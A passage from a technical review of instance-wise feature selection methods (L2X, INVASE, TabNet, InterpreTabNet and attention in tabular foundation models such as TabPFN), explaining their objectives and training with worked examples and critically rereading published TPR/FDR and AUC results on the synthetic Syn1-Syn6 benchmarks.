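On Syn6, where both halves have five planted features, the lasso and the forest both scored 60/40. Any list of X11 plus four of the inputs X3 to X10 gets this score. The forest's advantage on Syn2 and Syn3 therefore disappears when the two rules alternate.

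## L2X and INVASE: a separate feature list for each instance

L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) can score above the limit for a single shared list on Syn4 to Syn6 because their selectors return a separate feature list for each row. The training data don't include the correct lists, so both methods train the selector to improve the predictor's output. They differ in how they keep the lists short and how they use the predictor's errors to update the selector.

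### What L2X maximises

Chen and colleagues start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each row, L2X picks a set S of k features, and it tries to make the mutual information between the shown values and the label as large as possible:

I(X_S; Y) = E[log p(Y | X_S)] − E[log p(Y)]

The second term does not depend on S, so only the first affects the choice of S. Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector picks, for each row x, the set S that minimizes the expected value of −log p(Y | x_S), where Y is drawn from p(Y | x).

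In a Syn1 row with X1 = 1.5 and X2 = 0.8, label 1 has a probability of 0.23. Someone who sees both values can predict this probability, which gives an expected −log p of 0.54. If they see X1 and X7 instead, they can only predict 50%, which gives 0.69, so {X1, X2} is the better set.

Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, lists the training goal as a difference between the two methods: L2X maximises the mutual information between the shown values and the label, while INVASE minimises the KL divergence between p(Y | x) and p(Y | x_S). For lists of a given length, the two goals are equivalent, because this mutual information and the expected KL divergence add up to the mutual information between the full row and the label, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

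The true p(Y | x_S) is unknown, and there is a different one for every possible S, 462 of them for lists of five out of 11 inputs. L2X replaces them all with a single predictor q, which receives the row with zeros in place of the hidden inputs. For any q,

E[log q(Y | X_S)] ≤ E[log p(Y | X_S)]

because a forecaster gets the best expected log score by stating the true odds. The two sides are equal only when q is exactly right. The left side is called a variational lower bound, and L2X trains both networks to raise it. The predictor raises it by forecasting better from the values it gets, and the selector by choosing more informative values.

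### Drawing k features with a soft mask

A selector that makes all-or-nothing choices is hard to train. A small change in its weights usually leaves the chosen set as it was, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. L2X gets around this by drawing soft choices from the Concrete distribution, also known as the Gumbel-softmax:

1. The selector gives each input i a probability p_i, and these add up to 1.
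2. For each input, L2X draws a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and computes G_i = −log(−log u_i).
3. It computes C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with fresh random numbers until it has k such vectors, and takes the largest value for each input: V_i = max C_i.
5. The predictor receives V_i · x_i for every input.

The temperature τ controls how close each draw comes to a clean choice of one input. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1. Suppose there are three inputs with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and k = 2. If the random numbers are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 for the first draw and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, the result is:

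| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability p | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| First draw | 0.012 | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Second draw | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mask V | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.000 |

With X1 = 1.5 and X2 = 0.8, the predictor receives 1.5, 0.79 and 0. V changes smoothly with the probabilities, so ordinary backpropagation can carry the predictor's error back to the selector.

After training, L2X deterministically returns the k inputs with the largest weights. This takes one pass through the selector per row, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP evaluate the model on thousands of altered versions of each row.

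The k draws are independent, so two of them can land on the same input, and the predictor then sees fewer than k values. This matters most on Syn1. Even if the selector puts all its weight on X1 and X2, two draws cover both at most half the time. In the other passes the predictor sees only one of them, which gives no information about the label. With k = 5 and equal weight on five planted features, all five appear together in only about 4% of passes. Training and use therefore differ, because the final top-k step does not repeat inputs.

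### Why every L2X list has the same length

L2X requires the user to set k, the number of features selected per row, before training. Its objective doesn't penalize selecting more features, and adding a feature never reduces the mutual information, so without a limit the best selection would be the whole row. L2X therefore sets the limit through the number of draws, and its last step always returns k features. A user can try several values of k, but each value applies to every row.

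The weights do not show how many inputs matter in a row either. They add up to 1 and apply to the same draws, so they only rank the inputs. Suppose only X1, X2 and X11 are planted in a Syn4 row, and the selector gives each a third of its weight. With k = 5, the five draws during training correctly land on these three inputs, but the last step still adds two more with weights near zero.

### How INVASE prices features

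INVASE has no fixed length. It charges a price λ for each selected feature and minimises

E[ KL( p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_S) ) + λ · |S(x)| ]

where |S(x)| is the number of features selected for row x. The selector gives each input its own probability p_i of being shown, independent of the others. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so three of them can be near 1 on one row and five on the next. The chance of drawing a particular mask s, with entries 0 or 1, is

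π(s | x) = Π_i p_i^(s_i) · (1 − p_i)^(1 − s_i)

INVASE trains two more networks alongside the selector. The predictor sees the row with the hidden inputs set to zero. Yoon also gives it the mask itself, so that it can tell a hidden input from one whose value happens to be zero. The baseline network sees the full row. One training step goes as follows:

1. The selector computes the probabilities p_i for each row in a batch.
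2. For each input, a coin with bias p_i decides whether to show it. The results form the mask s.
3. The predictor forecasts the label from the masked row, and the baseline from the full row. Each gets a loss, the negative log of the probability it gave to the true label.
4. Both networks update their weights to reduce their own loss.
5. The selector updates its weights θ with step size η:

θ ← θ − η · (predictor loss − baseline loss + λ|s|) · ∇ log π(s | x)

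*Toward Causal-Aware RL* (Sun and Wang, 2022) describes step 5 as a policy gradient, the reinforcement learning technique of trying an action, scoring it and making high-scoring actions more likely. The selector's update uses only the score of the mask it drew, so the gradient never passes through the coin flips.

The formula is easier to read for a single input. Let a_i be the selector's raw output for input i, with p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−a_i)). The derivative of log π with respect to a_i is s_i − p_i. Averaged over all masks, the change in a_i for a given row is therefore

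−η · p_i (1 − p_i) · (average cost with input i shown − average cost with it hidden)

where the cost is the bracket in step 5. An input becomes more likely to be shown if showing it cuts the predictor's loss by more than λ. An irrelevant input costs λ and cuts nothing, so its probability shrinks.

### What the baseline network is for

According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of explanation methods, the selector uses the baseline mainly to reduce variance. The Syn1 row with X1 = 1.5 and X2 = 0.8 shows how. The values in the table are for the case where both networks have learned the true odds, and they leave out the penalty.

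| Inputs shown | Loss if label is 0 (77%) | Loss if label is 1 (23%) | Minus baseline, label 0 | Minus baseline, label 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1, X2 | 0.26 | 1.46 | 0 | 0 |
| X1, X7 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 | −0.77 |

Without the baseline, the correct mask gets a bad score of 1.46 whenever the unlikely label comes up. With the baseline, the correct mask scores zero for either label, and the wrong mask averages 0.15. The scores are still noisy, and the wrong mask scores better than the correct one 23% of the time.

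Subtracting the baseline's loss does not change the average update, because that loss does not depend on the mask and ∇ log π averages to zero over masks drawn from π. The average is zero because the mask probabilities always add up to 1.

### Choosing λ

Sun and Wang note that a large λ makes the selector pick nothing. Early in training the predictor is still poor, so selecting a useful feature helps it little, but the penalty for selecting it applies immediately. Their variant, IC-INVASE, raises λ gradually from zero. It also penalises lists whose length differs from a target, which starts at half the number of features and falls to zero during training. In their own runs on Syn5, plain INVASE reached a TPR of 82.1% and an FDR of 1.0%, while IC-INVASE, with λ rising to 0.2, reached a TPR of 99.3% and an FDR of 1.6%.

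Changing λ can drastically change INVASE's results. Ellinson and colleagues ran INVASE on a version of Syn1 with 100 inputs and measured F1, the harmonic mean of TPR and precision. F1 was 100 at λ = 0.6 and 0 at λ = 1.2, the value they got from tuning on held-out data.

These values also show that the code does not apply the penalty as the formula is written. Seeing X1 and X2 can reduce the expected loss on a row by at most log 2, or 0.69, but at λ = 0.6 selecting both would add a penalty of 1.2. A selector that minimised the published objective would therefore choose nothing, yet INVASE found both inputs. The code probably divides λ by the number of inputs, as the loss of Hide&Seek does, which would reduce the penalty for the pair to 0.012. Someone who reimplements INVASE from the formula with the published λ could easily get empty feature lists.

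### Length, gradients and running time

| | L2X | INVASE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List length | k, the same for every row | varies by row, depending on λ |
| Networks | selector, predictor | selector, predictor, baseline |
| How the selector learns | backpropagation through a soft mask | scores of randomly drawn masks |
| Differentiable end to end | yes | no |
| Running time in the 2026 rerun | 3 seconds | 1 hour 19 minutes |

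The times cover training on 10,000 rows and explaining another 10,000, on the same hardware. Ellinson and colleagues attribute INVASE's slowness to its policy gradient. This is plausible because backpropagation gives a separate gradient for each entry of the mask, whereas a sampled mask yields one number for all 11 inputs, so the selector needs many more samples to learn which input was responsible. Chen and colleagues rejected policy-gradient training for L2X because its gradients are noisier in practice.

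The gap in running time also reflects the training settings. The rerun trained INVASE for 10,000 passes over the data in batches of 1,000 rows, or 100,000 updates, while Hide&Seek made 500 updates and took 5 seconds. Software matters too, since Sun and Wang found their PyTorch version of INVASE four to five times faster than the original Keras code. At that rate, the 79 minutes would fall to between 16 and 20, which is still hundreds of times longer than L2X took.

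### What each method first showed

Chen and colleagues compared L2X with SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and two scores based on the gradient of the explained network. One of these, saliency, ranks inputs by the absolute size of the gradient, and the other multiplies the gradient by the input's value. They set k to the true number of planted features each time.

The median rank cannot show whether a method, including L2X, missed the switch, so L2X's lead on the switch dataset, mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence than it seems. Each row has five planted features, so the best possible median rank is 3. A method that ranks four of them first and the switch last among the 10 inputs gives them ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the median is still 3. Gradient scores are likely to make this mistake, because away from zero a small change in the switch does not alter the label's odds.

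Yoon et al. graded INVASE with TPR and FDR, which do reflect such a miss. The next table compares their figures for INVASE and L2X, as reprinted by Peng and colleagues, with the medians from the rerun by Ellinson and colleagues. Both experiments used 10,000 training rows. The last column gives the average score of a random list as long as the one L2X had to return in the rerun. All entries are TPR/FDR in percent.

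| Dataset | INVASE, 2019 | INVASE, 2026 | L2X, 2019 | L2X, 2026 | Random list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn1 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 30/70 | 18/82 |
| Syn2 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 75/25 | 36/64 |
| Syn3 | 92.0/0 | 91/0 | 69.4/30.6 | 43/57 | 36/64 |
| Syn4 | 99.8/10.3 | 90/4 | 79.5/21.8 | 44/65 | 45/64 |
| Syn5 | 84.8/1.1 | 83/1 | 74.8/26.3 | 53/57 | 45/64 |
| Syn6 | 90.1/7.4 | 90/9 | 83.3/16.7 | 53/47 | 45/55 |

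INVASE performed well. Its TPR of 91% on Syn3 means that it missed one of the four planted features, probably X8, the weakest, on about a third of the rows. With a million training rows, its TPR on Syn3 rose to 100%.

On the switching datasets, nearly all of INVASE's misses in the rerun are of X11. INVASE leaves X11 out on about half of the rows because the predictor can infer its sign from the fact that it was left out. Counting X11 as found would raise the TPR to at least 99.8% on all three datasets. INVASE does not always make this mistake on Syn4, where the TPR was 99.8% in the 2019 run and 98.6% in Sun and Wang's.

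L2X did much worse in the rerun than in 2019, and on Syn4 it did no better than a random list. This seems to be partly because it had too few training rows. When Ellinson and colleagues trained it once on a million rows, it scored 100/0 on Syn1 and 83/32 on Syn4. It is not surprising that L2X needs more data, since Syn1 labels are close to coin flips and at least half of L2X's training passes hide one of the two inputs that matter.

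### Five slots for three features

The fixed k also hurts L2X on Syn4. When X11 is negative, at least two entries in a list of five are false discoveries, which puts the average FDR at 20% at best, as noted earlier. A shorter list avoids these false discoveries but leaves out planted features when X11 is positive and five inputs matter. Ellinson and colleagues tried all three lengths:

| k | Best possible TPR/FDR on Syn4 | L2X |
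| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100/20 | 44/65 |
| 4 | 90/12.5 | 36/65 |
| 3 | 80/0 | 27/65 |

At k = 3, L2X no longer has to choose any irrelevant input, yet its FDR stays at 65%. Its poor score in the rerun therefore comes mostly from ranking irrelevant inputs above relevant ones, rather than from forced false discoveries.

The fixed length mattered more in 2019. L2X's TPR of 79.5% and FDR of 21.8% on Syn4 are only possible with lists of four features. With that FDR, lists of five would give a TPR of at least 97%, and lists of three a TPR of at most 67%. A perfect ranking cut off at four features would have a TPR of 90% and an FDR of 12.5%. L2X was about 10 points worse on each, so roughly half of its errors came from the fixed k. INVASE, which has no such limit, had an FDR of 10.3% and found nearly every planted feature.

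## TabNet and attention masks read as feature selections

L2X and INVASE use separate networks to choose the features and to predict the label. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2021) uses one network for both. It processes a row in several steps. At each step it computes a mask from the row and multiplies every input by its mask entry, an attention weight between 0 and 1. Many of these weights are exactly zero, so people may read the inputs with non-zero weights as the selected features. TabNet is also smaller than INVASE, with 26,000 parameters on Syn1 to Syn3 and 31,000 on Syn4 to Syn6, compared with 101,000 for INVASE.

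### One decision step

Arık and Pfister used four steps on Syn1 to Syn3 and five on Syn4 to Syn6. Step i handles a row x as follows:

1. A small layer turns a_(i−1), a summary vector from the previous step, into one score per input.
2. TabNet multiplies each score by a prior P_(i−1), which depends on how much weight that input has already had.
3. A function called sparsemax turns the products into the mask M_i, whose entries add up to 1.
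4. A larger block f_i receives M_i · x, the row with each input multiplied by its mask entry, and returns two vectors, d_i and a_i.
5. The vector d_i counts towards the prediction, and a_i goes to the next step.

The first step has no predecessor, so TabNet computes a_0 by passing the unmasked row through a block like f_i. After the last step, TabNet replaces the negative entries of every d_i with zero, sums the vectors, and applies one linear layer to the sum.

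### Where the exact zeros come from

Most attention layers use softmax, which gives input j the weight e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k), where z_j is its score. An exponential is always positive, so no input ever gets a weight of zero. Sparsemax instead subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

weight of j = max(z_j − τ, 0), with τ set so that the weights add up to 1

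With scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, τ would be 0.2 if only the first input had a positive weight. But the second score is above 0.2, so the second input would get a positive weight too. With two positive weights, τ = (1.2 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The third score is below that, so the third input gets zero weight.

| Input | Score | Softmax | Sparsemax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
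| X2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| X7 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |

X7 would get a weight of zero for any score up to 0.5. At a score of 0.6, its weight would be 0.07.

### The prior and the entropy penalty

The prior discourages TabNet from using the same input at every step. Each input's prior is the product of γ − M_s over all earlier steps s, where γ is a constant of at least 1. Arık and Pfister used γ = 1.5 on Syn4 to Syn6. After the sparsemax mask above, the priors would be 0.8 for X1, 1.2 for X2 and 1.5 for X7. If the next step produced the same three scores, multiplying them by the priors would give 0.96, 0.96 and −0.75. The new mask would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so X1 would no longer have more weight than X2.

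TabNet can give weight to the same input at more than one step even with γ = 1, the setting that Arık and Pfister describe as allowing each feature at only one step. Multiplying a negative score by a small prior moves it towards zero, so among inputs with equal negative scores, the ones TabNet has already used have higher products. An input that gets a weight of 1 has a prior of zero from then on, but it gets weight again if all the other products are negative.

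The entropy penalty makes each mask concentrate on few inputs. It adds λ_sparse times the entropy −Σ_j M_j log M_j, averaged over rows and steps, to the training loss. The entropy is 0 when one input has all the weight, 0.61 for the mask (0.7, 0.3, 0) and 1.10 for three equal weights. Using a new input at the next step does not increase the penalty, whereas INVASE adds λ to its loss for every feature on the list. A row's list over all steps can therefore be long even if each mask uses few inputs.

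### What a zero guarantees

If the mask entry for X7 is zero at step i, f_i receives zero in place of X7's value. If the entry is zero at every step, the value of X7 never enters the sum behind the prediction. A zero entry is a stronger exclusion than a small softmax weight, because a later layer can scale a small weighted value back up.

The value of a feature with a zero mask entry can still affect the prediction indirectly, because the masks depend on the summaries and a_0 is computed from the whole row. On Syn4, TabNet could detect the sign of X11 in the unmasked pass, select X1 and X2 when it is negative and X3 to X6 when it is positive, and never give X11 any weight. Arık and Pfister write that a feature with a zero entry "should have no contribution to the decision", but this is true only of its direct effect. The indirect effect is a form of leakage, and *Local Feature Selection without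 Label or Feature Leakage* found that TabNet tends to select X11 late.

A non-zero weight does not guarantee that a step uses the feature, because the block f_i may ignore an input that the mask lets through. The size of the weight is also hard to interpret. If X3 = 2 has a weight of 0.1, f_i receives 0.2, but a coefficient ten times larger in its first layer cancels the scaling. The entries of each mask must add up to 1, so even a step that has nothing useful to do gives weight to some input.

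TabNet's mask entries sum to 1 at each step, so at most one can exceed 0.5. Hide&Seek selects every input with a mask entry above 0.5, so the two methods can't be compared directly. Computing TPR and FDR for TabNet would require a different cut-off, and the scores would depend on it.

### The aggregate mask is a proposal

To get one importance score per input, Arık and Pfister combine the masks of all steps. They weight step i by η_i, the sum of the positive entries of d_i:

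importance of j = Σ_i η_i M_i,j / Σ_i η_i

"TabNet: Attentive Interpretable Tabular Learning" reasons that if f_i were linear, the mask entry would correspond to the feature's importance. Although f_i is not linear, the network combines the outputs of the steps linearly, so a step with larger outputs should count for more. The paper "simply propose[s]" η as the measure of a step's contribution. It does not prove that an input's importance matches how much the prediction changes when the input is removed.

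The two can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose d_i has two entries, and the final layer subtracts the second from the first. Step 1 puts all its weight on X7 and outputs (3, 3). Step 2 puts all its weight on X3 and outputs (1, 0). The total is (4, 3), so the final score is 1. All of it comes from step 2, because the two entries of step 1's output cancel. But η is 6 for step 1 and 1 for step 2, so the aggregate mask gives X7 an importance of 86% and X3 only 14%. Using the final layer's coefficients in η would fix this example, but f_i would still be nonlinear.

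### Masks on Syn2 and Syn4

Arık and Pfister published pictures of the masks for Syn2 and Syn4. On Syn2, nearly all the weight falls on the four planted features, X3 to X6. On Syn4, one mask concentrates on X11, and X7 to X10, which belong to neither feature group, have weights close to zero.

This is good evidence that the masks can find planted features, including a switch. But Arık and Pfister's description of Syn4 counts an input as irrelevant only if neither rule uses it. On a row with negative X11, weight on X3 to X6 is also a mistake, which their description does not cover. A global list of X1 to X6 and X11 would fit the description equally well, even though its average FDR is 43%. They report no TPR or FDR, which would have shown whether the masks make this mistake, and the 2026 rerun by Ellinson and colleagues does not include TabNet among its eight methods.

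The pictures also come from different models than the AUC scores. Arık and Pfister trained the models for the pictures on 10 million rows instead of 10,000, because the larger samples gave sharper masks. These models had wider layers (32 units instead of 16) and a weaker entropy penalty, with λ_sparse at 0.001, down from 0.01 on Syn2 and 0.005 on Syn4. The masks were sharper despite the weaker penalty, so the extra data probably sharpened them. Masks from models trained on 10,000 rows are likely to be blurrier than the published ones.

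### InterpreTabNet

In *InterpreTabNet*, Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue that it is hard to tell which inputs matter from TabNet's masks, because the masks are often dense and different steps highlight the same inputs. They draw each mask from a Gumbel-softmax distribution, which L2X also uses, so that a step highlights about one input per row. They also reward the network for making the masks differ between steps. The reward is r_M times the KL divergence between the masks' distributions, which is large when one step gives high weight to inputs that get almost none in another.

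The reward could lead a step to select an irrelevant input. Syn1 has only two relevant features, so a network with four steps and one input per step must either reuse a relevant feature or pick an irrelevant one. Si and colleagues answer this objection with census data, on which a two-step TabNet used every feature and their model selected a few. This shows that their model selects fewer features, but not whether it selects the right ones, because the relevant features in census data are unknown. Reporting the FDR on Syn1 would have tested the objection directly.

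On the six synthetic datasets they report test AUC, averaged over 20 runs:

| Dataset | InterpreTabNet | Best other method | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn1 | 0.696 | 0.690 (INVASE) | +0.006 |
| Syn2 | 0.885 | 0.892 (TabNet) | −0.007 |
| Syn3 | 0.899 | 0.902 (INVASE) | −0.003 |
| Syn4 | 0.790 | 0.787 (INVASE) | +0.003 |
| Syn5 | 0.791 | 0.789 (TabNet) | +0.002 |
| Syn6 | 0.880 | 0.878 (TabNet) | +0.002 |

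InterpreTabNet leads on four of the six datasets, but its leads on Syn4 to Syn6 are smaller than the standard deviation between its own runs (0.003 to 0.008). Si and colleagues ran only their own model and copied the other scores from the TabNet paper. They also set r_M separately for each dataset, from 3,000 to 5,250, compared with 9 on the census data. They take the result as a sign that the model is faithful to the rule behind the data, although test AUC does not use the list of planted features.

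The only mask comparison that Si and colleagues published on planted data is probably mislabeled. The caption names Syn3, and the text lists features 2 to 5 as the ones that determine the label. Si and colleagues count from zero, so these are X3 to X6, the planted features of Syn2. Syn3 uses X7 to X10. The AUCs in the caption, 0.899 for InterpreTabNet and 0.897 for TabNet, match the Syn3 column of their table. A model could not reach 0.899 on Syn3 from four irrelevant inputs, so the figure probably shows masks from Syn2. If so, it supports their claim, since InterpreTabNet's masks are brighter than TabNet's on these four inputs.

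Si and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students which of five figures was best for determining the important features, and 13 chose InterpreTabNet's. The students judged how easy the figures were to read and had no correct answer to compare them with.

### Attention in tabular foundation models

The more recent tests concern TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a new table, it reads the labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without further training. Each cell has its own vector, and so does each row's label. Softmax attention determines how much each vector draws on the others.

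*TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) extends TabPFN to tables with thousands of columns. It measures feature importance by the attention between the label and each feature, averaged over rows, layers and attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). Kolberg and colleagues tested these scores on synthetic tables with k planted features by measuring the fraction of them ranked in the top k, which is the TPR of a list of the correct length. The attention scores did about as well as a random forest's impurity importance, but Kolberg and colleagues advise caution with real biomedical data.

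*TabOmics* (2026), which introduces a similar model, repeats this test with more columns and reports ranking AUC. Each table has 200 to 30,000 inputs, of which 3, 5 or 7 are planted and the rest are noise. The model learns from only 50 labeled rows, and there are 15 tables at each width. The TabOmics model's attention scores had an AUC between 0.826 and 0.859 at every width, and TabPFN-Wide did about equally well. The random forest's AUC fell from 0.728 to 0.532.

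The forest's poor result is compatible with the earlier tie because ranking AUC also depends on how features are ordered far below the top k. A tree grown on 50 rows has at most 49 splits, so a forest of 100 trees can use at most 4,900 inputs. In a table with 30,000 inputs, at least 25,100 have an importance of exactly zero, and a planted feature among them is tied with nearly all the noise, whereas attention gives every input a distinct score.

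A ranking with an AUC of 0.85 is still far from a usable selection. In a table with 30,000 inputs, a planted feature ranks below about 4,500 noise inputs on average. That average may combine some planted features that the model ranks at the top with others that it misses completely.

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN an easier task, with 1,500 labelled rows and two planted features. As they added noise features to raise the number of inputs from 4 to 512, the two planted features ranked first and second by attention every time. The ranking also held with 16 inputs and 6,000 rows when they flipped up to 35% of the labels. However, where attention went depended on the layer. In the standard set-up with six noise inputs, attention in layer 3 went mostly to the label. In the middle layers it spread across the features, then began to concentrate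 on the planted ones, and it was still on them in the twelfth and last layer.

### Does attention show what the model uses?

Given these results, attention seems a reasonable way to rank features quickly. Attention scores come from the same pass as the prediction, while methods such as SHAP have to evaluate the model many times. With few rows and many columns, attention scores also rank features better than a forest does. But ranking the planted features well does not show that the model relied on them, and two of the experiments distinguish accurate ranking from reliance.

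In the *TabOmics* experiment, TabPFN-Wide's attention scores still ranked the features well at 30,000 inputs, but its predictions had a test AUC of 0.484, no better than guessing. Dilution is a possible cause, since softmax gives every noise input some weight. If each of 5 planted features had 100 times the weight of a noise input, they would rank first but receive only 1.6% of the total attention, or 500 / (500 + 29,995).

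The opposite happened when Hu and Ghelichi added nonlinear transformations of the two planted features to a table with 512 inputs. Test AUC stayed high, but the transformed copies sometimes pushed planted features out of the top two by attention score. In the case they plotted, with eight copies, the second planted feature also fell out of SHAP's top two. TabPFN was probably using the copies, so the attention scores described the model fairly but were wrong about the rule. In a table full of correlated genes, a reader could not tell which of the two cases applied.

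An older objection is that attention weights cannot show by themselves whether a feature pushes the prediction up or down, because they are never negative. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) checks whether explanations of text classifiers get this direction right. Most methods often got it wrong, and raw attention improved a lot when combined with the sign of the gradient. Direction matters for explaining a decision to the person it affects, but not for feature selection, because TPR and FDR depend only on which features are selected.

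The larger gap for instance-wise selection is that none of the three transformer tests includes a switch feature. Their planted features are the same in every row, as in Syn1 to Syn3, and the scores are averaged over many rows, so each table gets a single ranking. With this averaging, a model that used the right features on each row of Syn4 would still get one ranking that mixes X1 to X6 and X11. *TabOmics* computes scores for each test row before averaging them, so a test on Syn4 to Syn6 would mostly require skipping the averaging.

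## Reading the table of test AUCs

The best-known comparison on Syn1 to Syn6 is a table in the TabNet paper by Arık and Pfister. Each entry is a mean test AUC over repeated runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Row | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 0.578 ± 0.004 | 0.789 ± 0.003 | 0.854 ± 0.004 | 0.558 ± 0.021 | 0.662 ± 0.013 | 0.692 ± 0.015 |
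| Tree | 0.574 ± 0.101 | 0.872 ± 0.003 | 0.899 ± 0.001 | 0.684 ± 0.017 | 0.741 ± 0.004 | 0.771 ± 0.031 |
| Lasso | 0.498 ± 0.006 | 0.555 ± 0.061 | 0.886 ± 0.003 | 0.512 ± 0.031 | 0.691 ± 0.024 | 0.727 ± 0.025 |
| L2X | 0.498 ± 0.005 | 0.823 ± 0.029 | 0.862 ± 0.009 | 0.678 ± 0.024 | 0.709 ± 0.008 | 0.827 ± 0.017 |
| INVASE | 0.690 ± 0.006 | 0.877 ± 0.003 | 0.902 ± 0.003 | 0.787 ± 0.004 | 0.784 ± 0.005 | 0.877 ± 0.003 |
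| Global | 0.686 ± 0.005 | 0.873 ± 0.003 | 0.900 ± 0.003 | 0.774 ± 0.006 | 0.784 ± 0.005 | 0.858 ± 0.004 |
| TabNet | 0.682 ± 0.005 | 0.892 ± 0.004 | 0.897 ± 0.003 | 0.776 ± 0.017 | 0.789 ± 0.009 | 0.878 ± 0.004 |

INVASE has the highest mean test AUC on Syn1, Syn3 and Syn4, and TabNet on Syn2, Syn5 and Syn6. Arık and Pfister conclude that TabNet outperforms the tree ensembles, the lasso and L2X and is on par with INVASE.

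### What was trained for each row

Arık and Pfister describe all the competing methods as neural models, though they include a lasso and a tree ensemble. This is because they took the six rows for those methods from the INVASE experiments. Yoon's thesis chapter on INVASE reports the same 36 means and standard deviations, except that the lasso's mean on Syn4 is 0.514 in the thesis.

For each rival method's row, Yoon first ran a feature selector, then trained a new three-layer network with batch normalisation on the selected features and measured its AUC on 10,000 unseen samples. The Tree row therefore shows how well a neural network, not a tree model, predicts from the inputs that the trees ranked highest. The trees come from the extremely randomised trees method of Geurts, Ernst and Wehenkel (2006), a relative of the random forest that picks its cut-offs at random.

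Two of the table's rows involve no selector. For "No selection", the network received every input. For "Global", it received every input that matters for at least some examples. These are X1 and X2 on Syn1, and X1 to X6 plus X11 on Syn4. The same type of network made the predictions in all six rival rows, so the differences between them come from the inputs it received. TabNet made its own predictions, so its row differs from the others in both the selection and the predictor.

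### 100 inputs for the rivals, probably 11 for TabNet

Yoon ran these prediction experiments on data with 100 inputs. He kept the six labelling rules and added 89 noise inputs to the usual 11. Arık and Pfister do not mention this, and they probably trained TabNet on 11 inputs.

The parameter counts are the main evidence that the models had 11 inputs rather than 100. Arık and Pfister report 43,000 parameters for the competing methods' predictor. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* used three-layer networks with 200 hidden units for L2X and INVASE on these datasets. Leaving out batch normalisation, a two-output network of this kind has 43,002 parameters for 11 inputs and 60,802 for 100. TabNet's own counts of 26,000 and 31,000 also fit 11 inputs, since 100 inputs would raise them to about 39,000 and 45,000. The masks pictured in the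 2019 version of Arık and Pfister's paper also have 11 columns, although they come from models trained separately for the pictures.

The extra inputs make selection much harder. Yoon reports TPR and FDR (in percent) at 100 inputs:

| Dataset | INVASE | L2X | Tree | Lasso |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn1 | 100/0 | 6.1/93.9 | 49.9/50.1 | 2.5/97.5 |
| Syn2 | 100/0 | 81.4/18.6 | 100/0 | 4.0/96.0 |
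| Syn3 | 100/0 | 57.7/42.3 | 100/0 | 75.3/24.7 |
| Syn4 | 66.3/40.5 | 48.5/46.4 | 40.7/49.5 | 28.3/73.2 |
| Syn5 | 73.2/23.7 | 35.4/60.8 | 56.7/37.5 | 36.0/56.9 |
| Syn6 | 90.5/15.4 | 66.3/33.7 | 58.4/41.6 | 45.9/54.1 |

In the INVASE experiments with 11 inputs, L2X and the trees both selected exactly X1 and X2 on Syn1 (a score of 100/0). A network that receives only those two features has an AUC of 0.686, as the Global row shows. With 11 inputs, L2X and the trees would therefore have reached about 0.686 on Syn1 instead of 0.498 and 0.574, and TabNet's 0.682 would not have beaten them.

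The large standard deviation of the Tree row on Syn1 also makes sense at 100 inputs. A run scores about 0.69 if it finds both X1 and X2, and about 0.50 if it misses either. Scores between these limits can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.10, and only when the runs split fairly evenly between the two. The reported 0.101 suggests that the trees found the pair in a little under half of the runs, and that any given run may not have scored near the mean of 0.574.

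L2X also did better in Jethani and colleagues' experiments, with test AUCs of 0.752 on Syn4, 0.790 on Syn5 and 0.852 on Syn6. Its TPR and FDR on Syn4 were 78.5% and 22.0%, close to the earlier 11-input result (79.5% and 21.8%) and far from the 100-input one. With these AUCs, L2X would tie with TabNet on Syn5, and TabNet's lead would shrink from 0.098 to 0.024 on Syn4 and from 0.051 to 0.026 on Syn6.

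This mismatch affects the comparison between TabNet and INVASE, which had to discard 89 more inputs than TabNet and still matched it. It does not affect the comparison with Global, because the network in that row never sees the noise inputs. Later papers that copy the table, such as the InterpreTabNet paper, have the same mismatch.

### The highest possible test AUC

The rule of each dataset determines its ceiling AUC, the best score that any predictor could reach given the random labels.

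Let η be the true probability of label 1 for a random row, η′ the same for a second random row, and π the average of η, which is the share of positives. Call the larger of the two probabilities M and the smaller m. AUC counts only pairs with one positive and one negative. Given M and m, the row with the larger probability is the positive one with probability M(1 − m), and the row with the smaller probability is the positive one with probability m(1 − M). The ideal predictor ranks the row with M higher, so it is right in the first case only:

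ceiling AUC = E[M(1 − m)] / E[M(1 − m) + m(1 − M)]

The denominator is the chance that two random rows have different labels, 2π(1 − π). For the numerator, M is the average of η and η′ plus half the distance between them, so E[M] = π + E|η − η′|/2. The product Mm equals ηη′, which averages π² because the rows are independent. The numerator is therefore π(1 − π) + E|η − η′|/2, and dividing gives

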